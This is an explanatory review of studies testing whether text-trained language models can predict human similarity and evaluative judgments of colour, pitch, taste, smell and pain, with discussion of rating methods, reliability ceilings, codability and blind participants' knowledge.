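# Which human evaluative judgments can be learned from text alone, and which cannot

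## What is being predicted, and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict which word comes next. Researchers now routinely give such models the questions that psychologists ask human volunteers, and compare the answers. For example, they can ask a model trained on text how alike two tones are, how wrong a theft is, how painful a burn is, or how pleasant a smell is, and it will return a number each time. The model has no senses and owns nothing, so if its numbers are close to the human ones, the information presumably came from what people have written.

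John Locke held that a person blind from birth could not understand colour. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes research going back to the 1980s that complicates this view. In that research, blind people's judgments of which colours are alike often correlate well with sighted people's, though they vary more from person to person.

The studies of language models did not all measure the same thing, so their results need to be compared with some care. Together they suggest that the models do well on colour, pitch and morality, and badly on pain, taste, effort and physical risk.

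### Four kinds of judgment

Most of the evidence on colour and pitch consists of similarity judgments, which are ratings of how alike two stimuli are. Researchers can also compute similarity from how often people mistake one stimulus for another. In the best-known study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), volunteers heard pairs of sounds and rated them from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely similar). Judgments like these show how a domain is arranged but not what people like in it, since someone who loves high notes and someone who can't stand them may agree perfectly about which notes are close together.

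Another kind of rating measures how strongly a word relates to a sense. The standard collection is the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, a published set of average human ratings for thousands of words. Raters judged how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including interoception (sensing the inside of one's own body), and through actions of five parts of the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, point out that "pasta" and "roses" might both get high ratings for smell. "Sewage" presumably would too, since the scale measures how much smell is involved, not whether people enjoy it.

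An evaluative judgment is a person's verdict on how good, bad, pleasant, painful, costly or wrong something is. The questions about the theft, the burn and the smell all ask for one. The Glasgow Norms cover 5,553 English words and include an evaluative scale, valence, for how good or bad the thing named is. Xu and colleagues used both collections, so their study has a scale for valence and a scale for taste. A poor result on the taste scale would mean that a model misjudges how closely a word relates to tasting, not which foods people like.

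The last kind of judgment is a choice between options, such as walking up a hill or paying for the bus. The person has to weigh tiredness against money, and their choice shows which option they prefer but not by how much. A choice made after only reading about the options is a described preference, which may differ from what the person would choose after experiencing both.

Success on colour and pitch tasks does not show that a model can predict evaluative judgments. A model can arrange colours correctly around a wheel without predicting how much people like or dislike them. Predicting how much a burn hurts differs from that task in both the domain and the kind of judgment, so if a model succeeds at the first and fails at the second, the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

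### Putting the question to a model

The usual method is to give the model the instructions that the human volunteers read. Xu and colleagues did this, but on the Lancaster questions the models kept returning the reply that they have no biological body and cannot experience anything by sensing or moving. The researchers therefore changed the wording from how far "you" experience something to how far "human beings" do, and made the same change to the Glasgow questions. As a result, the models had to predict what people in general would report, whereas the volunteers had reported on themselves.

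The Lancaster instructions also pose a problem because they show raters images of the body parts. Xu and colleagues replaced the images with verbal descriptions, whereas *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), a study of how well models match both sets of norms, left out the body-part ratings because most of its models could not take images.

For similarity, Marjieh and colleagues used a short template with a sentence about the dataset, a sentence explaining the task and the scale from 0 to 1, three example pairs with their human ratings, and the new pair with its rating left blank. They collected ten ratings per pair from each model and averaged them. They used the same three examples throughout so that the prompt would reveal very little of the human data.

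Repeated sampling makes sense because a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters when the program picks one. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the chance, and used the probabilities themselves instead. When rating how familiar the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery" is, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of .768 to the answer 2, .195 to 3 and .037 to 1. Weighting each answer by its probability gives a rating of 2.158, which is finer-grained than the single answer 2.

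Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend a separate query for each item because earlier items in a conversation can influence later ratings. They suggest running a list in two different orders; if the two sets of ratings correlate below .96, the items are probably affecting one another. They also warn that without examples of the extremes, a model may keep its ratings too close to the middle of the scale. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 16 models how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute. Some models declined to answer by giving no number or by giving the lowest rating, which an analyst could mistake for a real judgment.

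The human judgment being predicted is nearly always an average over many people. Marjieh and colleagues used only such averages. Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of a model with individual people, using the agreement between one person and another as the benchmark.

### Correlation and the human ceiling

Most studies report agreement as a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. The Spearman correlation is the same measure computed on ranks instead of ratings, so it is 1 whenever both sets put the items in the same order, even if the ratings don't follow a straight line.

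A correlation of .60 may be poor or excellent depending on how noisy the human ratings are. To find out, researchers split the raters at random into two halves, average the ratings for each item within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Call the result r. Each half contains only half the raters and is therefore noisier than the full sample, so r understates how dependable the full averages are. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

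full-sample reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The highest correlation that a noise-free predictor can reach with the human averages, the human ceiling, is the square root of that:

human ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

Cumlin (2026) derives the square root in *Rho-Perfect*. The derivation treats each item's average rating as a true value plus noise, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in these averages that comes from the true values. If a second, similar group of people rates the same items, noise affects both sets of averages, and the correlation between them equals the reliability. A perfect predictor would output the true values, so noise would affect only the human averages, and the correlation would be the square root of the reliability, which is higher.

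Suppose the two halves correlate at .63. The reliability is then 1.26 / 1.63, or .77, and the ceiling is .88. A model that reaches .60 achieves about two thirds of the possible correlation and explains less than half of the variance that could be explained (.36 out of .77), but it would look almost perfect if .63 were taken as the limit. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, which deals with the same problem in brain recordings, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often make the mistake of treating split-half reliability as the maximum achievable correlation. One also has to check whether a published figure already includes the correction. The reliability of .63 that Marjieh and colleagues report for judgments of consonant sounds does include it, so the ceiling there is √.63, about .79.

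The ceiling depends on the dataset, and adding raters raises it. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe street scenes look to people, found a split-half correlation of only .356. This gives a reliability of .525 and a ceiling, which is the square root of reliability, of roughly .72. A single rating in that study had a reliability of .138. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k ratings has a reliability of k × .138 / (1 + (k − 1) × .138), so a perfect predictor would correlate at about .37 with one person's ratings and about .91 with the average of thirty people's.

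Noise in the model lowers the limit further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the human reliability by the model's own reliability before taking the square root. If reliability is .77 for the people and .90 for the model, the highest correlation one could expect drops from .88 to .83.

Ceilings also matter when comparing domains. In Cumlin's example from speech, a program predicts how people will rate a recording's sound quality. Its correlation with listeners' ratings was .873 over all recordings, against a ceiling of .954, but only .392 for recordings with bursts of distortion, against a ceiling of .701. Listeners' ratings of the distorted recordings were less reliable, which accounts for part of the drop, but the program was also clearly worse on them. Without the ceilings, one couldn't separate these two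 causes. Similarly, if people's ratings of tastes are noisier than their ratings of colours, a model could be equally good at both and still correlate less with taste. Marjieh and colleagues had reliability figures for only two of their six kinds of stimulus, pitch and consonants, so their results for colour and taste cannot be corrected for noise in the ratings.

"Human-level" can mean that a model agrees with the average rating as well as a typical person does, or that it reaches the ceiling. Matching the typical person is much easier, because one person's ratings include that person's quirks. Wan and colleagues report both marks for this reason. "Noise" here covers both a rater's passing inattention and lasting differences between people. Combining the two may do little harm for loudness, but it is a bigger problem for food. If half the raters love coriander and half think it tastes of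 soap, a model could match the average rating exactly and still be wrong about every rater.

### Right order, wrong size

Correlation does not measure calibration, which is whether predicted ratings are the right size. Suppose people rate five acts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, from very bad to very good, and a model rates them −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. Both correlations are exactly 1 because the model's ratings are the human ratings multiplied by 1.5. The model puts the acts in the right order, but its average absolute error is 0.6, and its rating is too extreme for every act that people rated above or below 0.

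Models' moral ratings tend to be too extreme, as a later section describes, but the models that Wan and colleagues tested bunched their ratings between 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale and used 6 and 7 less than people did. Wan and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. The further training generally brought the ratings closer to the human numbers but did not consistently improve the correlation, so a model's ratings can get closer to people's in size without matching their order any better.

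The size of a rating hardly matters for ranking a list of words, but it matters a great deal when someone has to weigh one thing against another. Suppose people rate the view from a hill at +3 and the tiredness of climbing it at −4, and decide by adding the two. The total is −1, so they stay at home. A model that rates views correctly but halves every rating of tiredness still gets the order right within each scale, but its total for the climb is +1, so it wrongly predicts that they will go.

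### What "text alone" covers

A text-only model, strictly speaking, is a language model trained on written language without images, sound or a body. Of the four main models that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 and PaLM fit this definition, but GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images, as have most leading models since 2023.

The question may also contain more than ordinary words. In the pitch experiment, people listened through headphones, while the models received the frequencies as numbers. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a model can identify one by arithmetic. Everyday language has no comparable way to encode a smell.

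A model's training text may also contain the ratings used to test it, because the Glasgow and Lancaster tables are public. Conde and colleagues advise testing on newly collected ratings, as Marjieh and colleagues did for pitch and consonants, or using fully open models whose training data anyone can search.

Human feedback is the hardest part of training to set aside. Developers tune most of the models in these studies on people's ratings or comparisons of their answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could bring in knowledge from outside language, since the people giving feedback have bodies. They doubt that it changes their findings, because the tuning method penalises a model for drifting far from its text-trained version. That is a fair defence for ratings of how much a word has to do with smelling, but a weaker one for evaluations, because the feedback consists of judgments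 about what is better or worse. Xu and colleagues also say that they cannot isolate the effect of feedback in models whose makers keep the details private.

When a tuned model that has also seen images predicts an evaluation badly, and has not merely declined to answer, text was evidently not enough, even with the tuning and images. Good predictions from such a model are harder to interpret, because they may or may not be due to text.

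## How felt experience gets into text, and what is lost

If a model's good predictions do come from text, sensations must leave traces in writing that a program without senses can use. When people write about tomatoes, sunsets or car repairs, they are mostly not trying to describe a sensation, but what they see and smell influences which words they put near one another. As a result, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, a pattern linguists call the distributional hypothesis. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper on language and the body, gives the example of "whale" and "dolphin", which both occur near "ocean" and "sea" but probably not near "balcony".

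### From word counts to a layout of colours

Suppose a program counts how often three colour words appear near three other words. The numbers here are invented.

| | near "ember" | near "autumn" | near "lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| orange | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| yellow | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The program can treat each row as an arrow in three-dimensional space and compare the directions of two arrows using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is .75 for red and orange, .69 for orange and yellow, and only .16 for red and yellow, so orange lies between the other two. Replacing all six words with nonsense syllables would not change the result, because the calculation doesn't depend on having seen a colour.

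Real programs work with far more words. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a program adjusts these lists until they predict well which words occur together. Large language models are much more complex but learn from the same kind of evidence. GPT models recover the whole colour wheel, as the next section describes.

One might guess that a program learns that blue is cold from phrases like "blue with cold". The psychologists van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, tested this. They had people's ratings of nine colour words on 17 scales, including cold–hot, unripe–ripe and like–dislike. To place blue on the cold–hot scale, they took embeddings trained on American fiction and computed

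cos(hot − cold, blue)

where each word stands for its list of numbers. When this score was one standard deviation higher, sighted people's ratings were on average .40 standard deviations higher. For people blind from birth the figure was .33.

They then deleted possible sources of the information from the fiction and retrained the embeddings. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and a scale word, about 1% of the text, made no meaningful difference. Next they asked 100 people for a word that goes with both halves of a pair such as yellow and ripe (a typical answer is "banana"). Deleting the sentences that contained the most common answers (242 words) removed 31% of the text and weakened the predictions substantially. Deleting 80% of the text by a different criterion did less harm, so the smaller amount of text does not seem to explain the drop. The embeddings apparently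 link red with ripe because "tomato" occurs near both words, even if nobody writes that ripe things are red.

Much of what people experience is lost when they write about it. One word can cover many sensations. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) point out in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that a cherry and a raspberry are both "red". Writers also leave out what everyone knows. Some smaller language models give "green" as the colour of a banana. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues attribute this to people naming an object's colour more often when it is unusual. Verdicts probably have the same bias, since people are more likely to write about a superb or disgusting meal than an ordinary one. Writers also often say that one climb was harder than another without saying how much harder, so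 the order is easier to recover from text than the size of the difference.

### Codability

Codability is how readily and consistently speakers of a language can put an experience into words. Its opposite is ineffability. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, distinguish a weak form, in which a particular language at a particular time cannot express a sensation, from a strong form, in which no language can. They also describe three ways to measure codability: whether the language has an expression for exactly that sensation, how quickly and uniformly speakers name it, and how well a listener can use the description to pick out the right thing.

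A speaker may get an idea across without a word for it. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue, so a speaker might say that something looks like "the shallow sea over sand". The listener then has to guess which shade of blue the speaker means, or whether the remark is about texture. English speakers have a similar problem describing smells. "Smells like a rose" names a source, while "stinky" and "fragrant" express whether the speaker likes the smell but don't describe it.

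English may therefore be better suited to recording people's judgments of smells than the smells themselves. If so, a text-trained model could predict how pleasant people find an odour better than which odours they find alike. However, Levinson and Majid remark that people may disagree about whether a perfume is stinky or fragrant, whereas they don't disagree in this way about whether something is blue or red.

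The difficulty with smells is not universal. The Jahai, nomadic hunter-gatherers who live along the border between Malaysia and Thailand, have over a dozen basic words for smells, one of which covers petrol, smoke and bat droppings. Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, compared ten Jahai men with ten English-speaking American men. Each man named 12 odours, such as cinnamon, onion and petrol, and 80 colour chips in his own words. To measure agreement on each item, the researchers used Simpson's Diversity Index:

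D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the total number of answers, n is the number of people who gave a particular answer, and D is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same. If seven people say "red" and three say "pink", D is (42 + 6) / 90, or .53.

In *Effing the ineffable*, Trott estimates from the published chart that the English speakers scored about .6 for colours and .1 for smells, while the Jahai scored about .3 and .25. The difference between the two Jahai scores was not statistically reliable. English speakers needed an average of 66 letters to describe a smell and 14 to describe a colour, while the Jahai needed fewer than five for either. One American struggled to describe the smell of cinnamon and, after several attempts, settled on a brand of chewing gum. The Americans even had an advantage, since they knew all the odours and the Jahai did not.

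The samples were small, and the Jahai scores for smell and colour are close partly because the Jahai agreed less about colours than the Americans did. But the Jahai also agreed more than the Americans about smells, so English speakers' trouble with odours is at least partly due to English. A model trained mainly on English text has the same gap in its training data. Jahai could hardly fill that gap, since only one of the ten Jahai men could be considered fully literate and little of the vocabulary is likely to have been written down. Even a precise word for a smell does not establish whether the smell is good or bad. The Jahai use their word for musty smells to describe mushrooms and old dwellings, not necessarily as a complaint, but they would not eat cooked food that smelled that way.

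### Other conditions that may matter

Codability is one of several conditions that could determine whether a judgment can be learned from text. These are all hypotheses, and evidence from particular domains can support or undermine them.

How much is lost also depends on whether there is a public scale to refer to. A frequency in hertz means the same to every reader, and so does a hex code, the six-character label computers use for a colour. Criminal law gives a rough public ranking of wrongs by punishing murder more severely than theft. Ratings of tiredness have no such standard, so one person's "7 out of 10" may be another's 4. Levinson and Majid note that people can settle quarrels about colour objectively, but not quarrels about taste or smell.

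The amount of writing on a subject should matter too. People have argued in writing about theft and lying for thousands of years, but few have recorded how tiring it is to carry a bag of shopping up a flight of stairs. A large amount of text can still give a distorted picture, though, as in the green bananas example.

Disagreement between people lowers the human ceiling, and it may also make the training text harder to learn from. If some writers love coriander and others hate it, a program that merges their views learns a lukewarm opinion that neither group holds. It could do better if the writers made clear which group they belonged to.

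Finally, some judgments depend on the judge's physical state at the time. The same soup tastes better to someone who is hungry than to someone who has just eaten, and the same stairs are harder to climb with flu. A model can learn from text that hungry people enjoy food more, but it cannot account for a particular person's hunger unless the question includes that information. Averaging over many raters cancels out much of this variation, so physical state should interfere more with predicting one person's choice at a given moment than with predicting an average rating.

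These conditions tend to occur together. English speakers have good words for colours, standard codes for them, plenty of writing about them and fairly high agreement. Bodily fatigue probably ranks lower on all four. If a model succeeds on colour and fails on fatigue, it is therefore hard to tell which condition made the difference. Cases where some conditions hold and others don't are more informative, and research on blindness provides some of them.

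### What people blind from birth know

Kim and colleagues asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at .81 for shape, .77 for texture and only .35 for colour. Yet colour was by far the easiest of the three for sighted people to describe, scoring .47 on the index used in the Jahai study, against .17 for texture and .11 for shape. If people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about colour.

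Their explanation is that blind people infer appearance from other knowledge. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is pink. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that such reasoning may be unnecessary, since word embeddings partly reproduce the human sortings without any mechanism for inference. The embeddings also contained much less information about animals' colours than about their shapes. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings, and that the embeddings made mistakes no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers.

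Either way, codability was not enough to convey animal colours. The list of conditions should also include whether a judgment can be inferred from something else that people write about. This condition may matter less for a model trained on enough text to pick up isolated facts. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly identifies aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink.

A later experiment by Kim's group found the same split between facts and reasons. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of 20 blind participants said bananas are commonly yellow, compared with nearly all of 19 sighted participants. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour and two books not to, and they reasoned similarly about invented objects from an imaginary island. Trott notes that some blind participants gave a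 sensible explanation for the wrong colour, saying that polar bears are black to absorb heat.

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, although Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that also learned from images.

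On average, a sighted person's answers correlated at .72 with the mean answers of a separate group of 40 sighted people, and a blind person's at .59. GPT-4's answers correlated at .50 with individuals' answers in both groups. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the mean of 40 people is much less noisy than one set of answers from a model. All three groups gave more colours to the objects whose use called for them. One blind participant reasoned that fairy-tale books are for children, and colours get a child's attention.

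The differences within pairs are a stricter test because the shape is roughly constant. GPT-4's differences correlated at .60 with those of blind people and .23 with those of sighted people, which fits the idea that GPT-4 and the blind participants share a source of information. But with 30 pairs, a correlation of .23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about .5, so this evidence is only suggestive.

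Models did well at judging whether someone could perceive a thing at all. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, Akshi, Pernell and colleagues (2024) gave blind people, sighted people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 short scenarios and asked how likely the person in them was to see or hear something. The scenarios varied the object's distance (next to the person, across the street or a block away), whether the person glanced or stared, and properties of the object such as its size. Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. Distance, duration and size affected GPT-4's answers much as they affected people's. But both models underestimated how well people can perceive, so they were miscalibrated even though distance and size are among the easiest scales for anyone to measure.

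People can also know a fact without giving it much weight in their judgments. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind people who knew that bananas are yellow still gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar objects were. A model could likewise know that a climb is tiring but give this too little weight.

Blind people are an imperfect stand-in for a text-only model because they still have their other senses. *Embodied language of emotions* describes a study in which sighted and blind Italians were asked where in the body people feel various emotions. The answers of all the groups correlated above .79 with one another. Estimates from Italian word embeddings correlated at only .29 with the answers of sighted people and .38 with those of people blind from birth. Embeddings are weak models by current standards, so a better model might close some of the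 gap. But the blind participants can feel fear and anger in their own bodies, so their agreement with sighted people does not show that anyone could learn this from words alone.

### Predicting a judgment and having the experience

Philosophers and linguists have given several reasons to think that text can never be enough, but they are arguing about different things. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem by asking how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. He argued that symbols mean something to their user only if some of them connect to what the user can sense and do. The counts for "ember", "autumn" and "lemon" are also a closed circle of symbols, yet they put orange in the right place. If Harnad is right, the program doesn't understand "orange", but its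 similarity ratings could still be accurate.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already connected to the world. In their formal scheme, a person can learn about the world through experience as well as reading, but a model has no counterpart to experience. They count a model's answer as sound if a well-informed person could have drawn all its conclusions from reliable sources. It follows that a model cannot draw on an experience that nobody has written down, directly or indirectly.

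*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that models with vision did no better than their text-only counterparts on a test of sensory contrasts, where accuracy ranged from 50% to 70%. One would expect training on images to help if a lack of grounding were holding models back. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, found mixed results for a model that links text to pictures and sounds. It tended to match sentences to pictures with the implied shape or colour, but not with the implied size or orientation. Neither result counts for much against Harnad, because pictures are a poor substitute for a body and convey neither smell nor pain.

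*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, uses a thought experiment to predict how a system that learns only from text will perform. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. This prediction could be wrong, and it depends on how much the octopus has overheard. Two islanders may never have discussed bears, but a language model's training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks. The argument still applies to things people rarely put into writing.

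In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Whatever this proves about the mind, Mary could already have predicted which colours people find alike, because the facts she knew included what people say. Similarly, if every pain had always felt twice as strong but people had written the same words and made the same choices, a model trained on their text would predict pain ratings exactly as well as it does now. A language model has far less information than Mary, however, because it has only what people happened to write.

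The cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that to test a text-only model, a researcher has to put the task into words and accept an answer in words. But if both can be put into words, some system trained on words alone could in principle produce the right answers. It could even be a giant lookup table that pairs every question with its answer, an idea Trott takes from the philosopher Ned Block. So no such test could prove that a judgment cannot be learned from text, and an experience that truly cannot be put into words could not be tested this way at all. Trott adds that a model may not find a solution, and that any solution it finds may differ from the one people use. He recommends varying the questions to expose shortcuts, but admits that this can never rule them out completely.

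Trott's argument shows that text could contain the right answers, but not that existing text does. Suppose a chemist makes a new molecule and asks thirty people to rate its smell from 1 to 10. The question and the ratings are easy to write down, but nobody has smelled the molecule before, so nobody has written about its smell. The thirty people can smell it, while a model would have to estimate their average rating from the molecule's structure and from what people have written about similar molecules, which might not be similar enough.

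## Colour, pitch and loudness

Colour and pitch should be among the easiest sensations for a model to learn about from text, because every colour on a screen has a hex code, every steady tone has a frequency, and many web pages pair these numbers with words. The smell of a newly made molecule, by contrast, has no written description. Most of the evidence comes from Marjieh and colleagues, who correlated similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human similarity judgments.

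| | What people judged | Human data | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones spanning two octaves | ratings | .92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | confusions | .89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours from violet to red | ratings | .84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | ratings | .57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt, sugar and quinine | confusions | .54 (GPT-3.5) |
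| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | ratings | .42 (GPT-3.5) |

Each figure is from the best of the three models, so it slightly overstates how well the models did overall, though all three exceeded .6 on pitch, loudness and colour.

For loudness and taste, the researchers converted people's confusions into similarities with the formula

similarity of x and y = √(p(x→y) × p(y→x) / (p(x→x) × p(y→y)))

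where p(x→y) is the share of trials on which people took x for y. If people take x for y 20% of the time and y for x 10% of the time, and identify them correctly 60% and 70% of the time, the similarity is √(.02 / .42), or .22.

The loudness result is probably the least informative of the high ones. Eight tones make only 28 pairs, and people confuse two tones more often when their decibel levels are closer, so a program that just subtracts one level from the other should do well.

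### A wheel and a spiral

Marjieh and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to see which features of human perception a model had reproduced, because a correlation doesn't show this. The method turns a table of similarities into a map by giving each stimulus a point and moving the points until similar stimuli are close together and dissimilar ones are far apart. If A is one unit from B, B is one unit from C, and A is two units from C, the three points lie on a straight line. If A is only one unit from C, they form a triangle.

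The colours in this experiment ranged in wavelength from violet at 434 nanometres to red at 674. Although violet and red are at opposite ends of this range, people find them fairly alike, so a map of people's ratings forms the familiar colour wheel. GPT-4's ratings also produced the wheel, on a set that the researchers had enlarged to 23 colours to fill the gaps. The hex codes make this result less remarkable, because they specify how much red, green and blue each colour contains, and the codes for vivid colours already form a ring. On the map of consonants, sounds made in the same part of the mouth, such as "b" and "p", were close together.

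Western listeners tend to hear pitches an octave, or 12 semitones, apart as especially alike. In the models' ratings, similarity fell as the tones got further apart but jumped up again at exactly 12 semitones. The map of pitch is therefore a spiral that makes one turn per octave, so that each C is near the next C as well as its immediate neighbours. The published spiral comes from GPT-3, which had learned from neither images nor sound. The researchers first averaged the ratings for all pairs with the same separation, which makes the spiral more regular than the raw ratings would.

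GPT-3's ratings peaked at the octave, which would not have happened if the model had only measured the distance between two frequencies. It must have picked up that doubling a frequency is special. Any introduction to music theory explains this, and a doubled number is easy to spot. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned the octave for 10 of the 13 pairs with an exact doubling. These explanations may not match how the model computed its ratings, but they show that it could describe the octave relationship in words. The models' ratings also tended to exaggerate the pattern compared with people's.

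### Lookup tables and arithmetic

The 25 tones were the notes of a keyboard from middle C upwards. Their exact frequencies appear in many online tables, so a model might have been looking up the notes. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues shifted each frequency at random by a tenth of a semitone, so that the numbers no longer matched any note. The correlations stayed high and even rose slightly, to .86 for GPT-3, .89 for GPT-3.5 and .95 for GPT-4, possibly because the shift made the exaggerated octaves less pronounced. This makes simple lookup unlikely, but the models could still have used arithmetic, because two tones an octave apart still have a frequency ratio of about 1.98 or 2.02 when they shift in opposite directions.

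GPT-4 might have been rating pairs of colours by calculating distances between their hex codes, so the researchers replaced the codes with the nearest standard colour names, such as "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge". The correlation with people's ratings was then .79. It was .77 with pictures of the two colours side by side, though this figure may be too low because GPT-4 gave only one rating per pair and saw no example ratings. It was .53 with lists of words that 17 British volunteers had associated with each colour.

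The test with colour names is weaker than it seems, because online tables list names like "guppie green" next to their hex codes, and a model could recover the codes at least roughly. With a list of associations, a model has much less to calculate with, and the result of .53 is still well above zero. Written associations therefore seem to carry information about which colours are alike, though less than codes and precise names do.

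*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a standard colour-difference formula with ratings of 93 colours by 426 people with normal colour vision. The formula uses no language model and is based on CIELAB, a coordinate system meant to match human perception. Its correlation with the human ratings was .71. GPT-4 did slightly better, at .77, and GPT-3.5, the text-only model, did worse, at .62.

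Kawakita and colleagues then removed the labels. They gave a program two tables of dissimilarities, one from people and one from a model, without revealing which row belonged to which colour. The program had to pair up the colours so that the distances agreed as well as possible, which meant choosing weights Γ to minimise

Σ (D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² × Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l)

Here D(i,j) is the difference people perceive between colours i and j, D′(k,l) is the corresponding difference between colours k and l for the model, and Γ(i,k) is how strongly the program pairs human colour i with model colour k. Pairing the colours is like trying to fit one unlabelled map over another.

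The program paired 85 of the 93 colours correctly using GPT-4's ratings, 11 using GPT-3.5's, 4 using the CIELAB formula and 5 using distances between the raw amounts of red, green and blue. Chance would give about 1. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply applying either formula. But the method is fragile. It paired only 7 colours correctly between people with normal vision and people with red-green colour blindness, even though the two groups' ratings correlated at .57. It also uses the sizes of the distances, not just their order, so a formula might fail partly because its distances are poorly calibrated.

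GPT-4 had also learned from images, which matters when using the contrast between 85 and 11 to judge what can be learned from text alone. Marjieh and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage to better training on text, noting that its lead over the average of the other two models was about as large for pitch (.16) and taste (.16) as for colour (.15). In Kawakita's experiment, showing GPT-4 the colours instead of their codes made the match slightly worse. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither rules out the possibility that training on images affected GPT-4's colour ratings.

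### Two readings of the consonant result

Marjieh and colleagues report human reliabilities of .95 for pitch and .63 for consonants, with the Spearman–Brown correction included. Their 2023 preprint gives .90 and .46. Applying the correction to those figures produces the later ones, so the preprint apparently left it out. Based on the corrected figures, the human ceilings are .97 for pitch and .79 for consonants.

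GPT-4's correlation of .92 for pitch is close to the ceiling by any measure. The .57 for consonants is harder to judge. If another 64 people rated the same recordings, their averages would probably correlate at about .63 with those of the original 64. GPT-4 came close to that, and the paper describes its performance as "on par with human performance". The preprint used the uncorrected figure of .46 for comparison, which made GPT-4 seem to have outperformed people.

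GPT-4's correlation of .57 is 72% of the ceiling of .79, and GPT-4 explains about half of the variance that a perfect predictor would. A researcher who would otherwise hire 64 people might still be happy with GPT-4's ratings, because the panel of listeners is noisy too. But GPT-4 misses much of what listeners have in common. Two very large panels would agree almost perfectly, while GPT-4's expected correlation with either would rise only to about .72.

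The .54 correlation for taste is hard to interpret without a reliability figure. It would be just over half of the highest possible correlation if the taste data were as reliable as the pitch data, but 85% of it if their reliability were only .40.

### Naming colours

A model could judge correctly which colours are alike and still draw the line between blue and green in the wrong place. Marjieh and colleagues tested this with 330 standard colour samples. The GPT models named every sample, choosing from a list of 15 names in English or Russian. Together, 103 native English speakers and 51 native Russian speakers did the same, though a typical person named only some of the samples.

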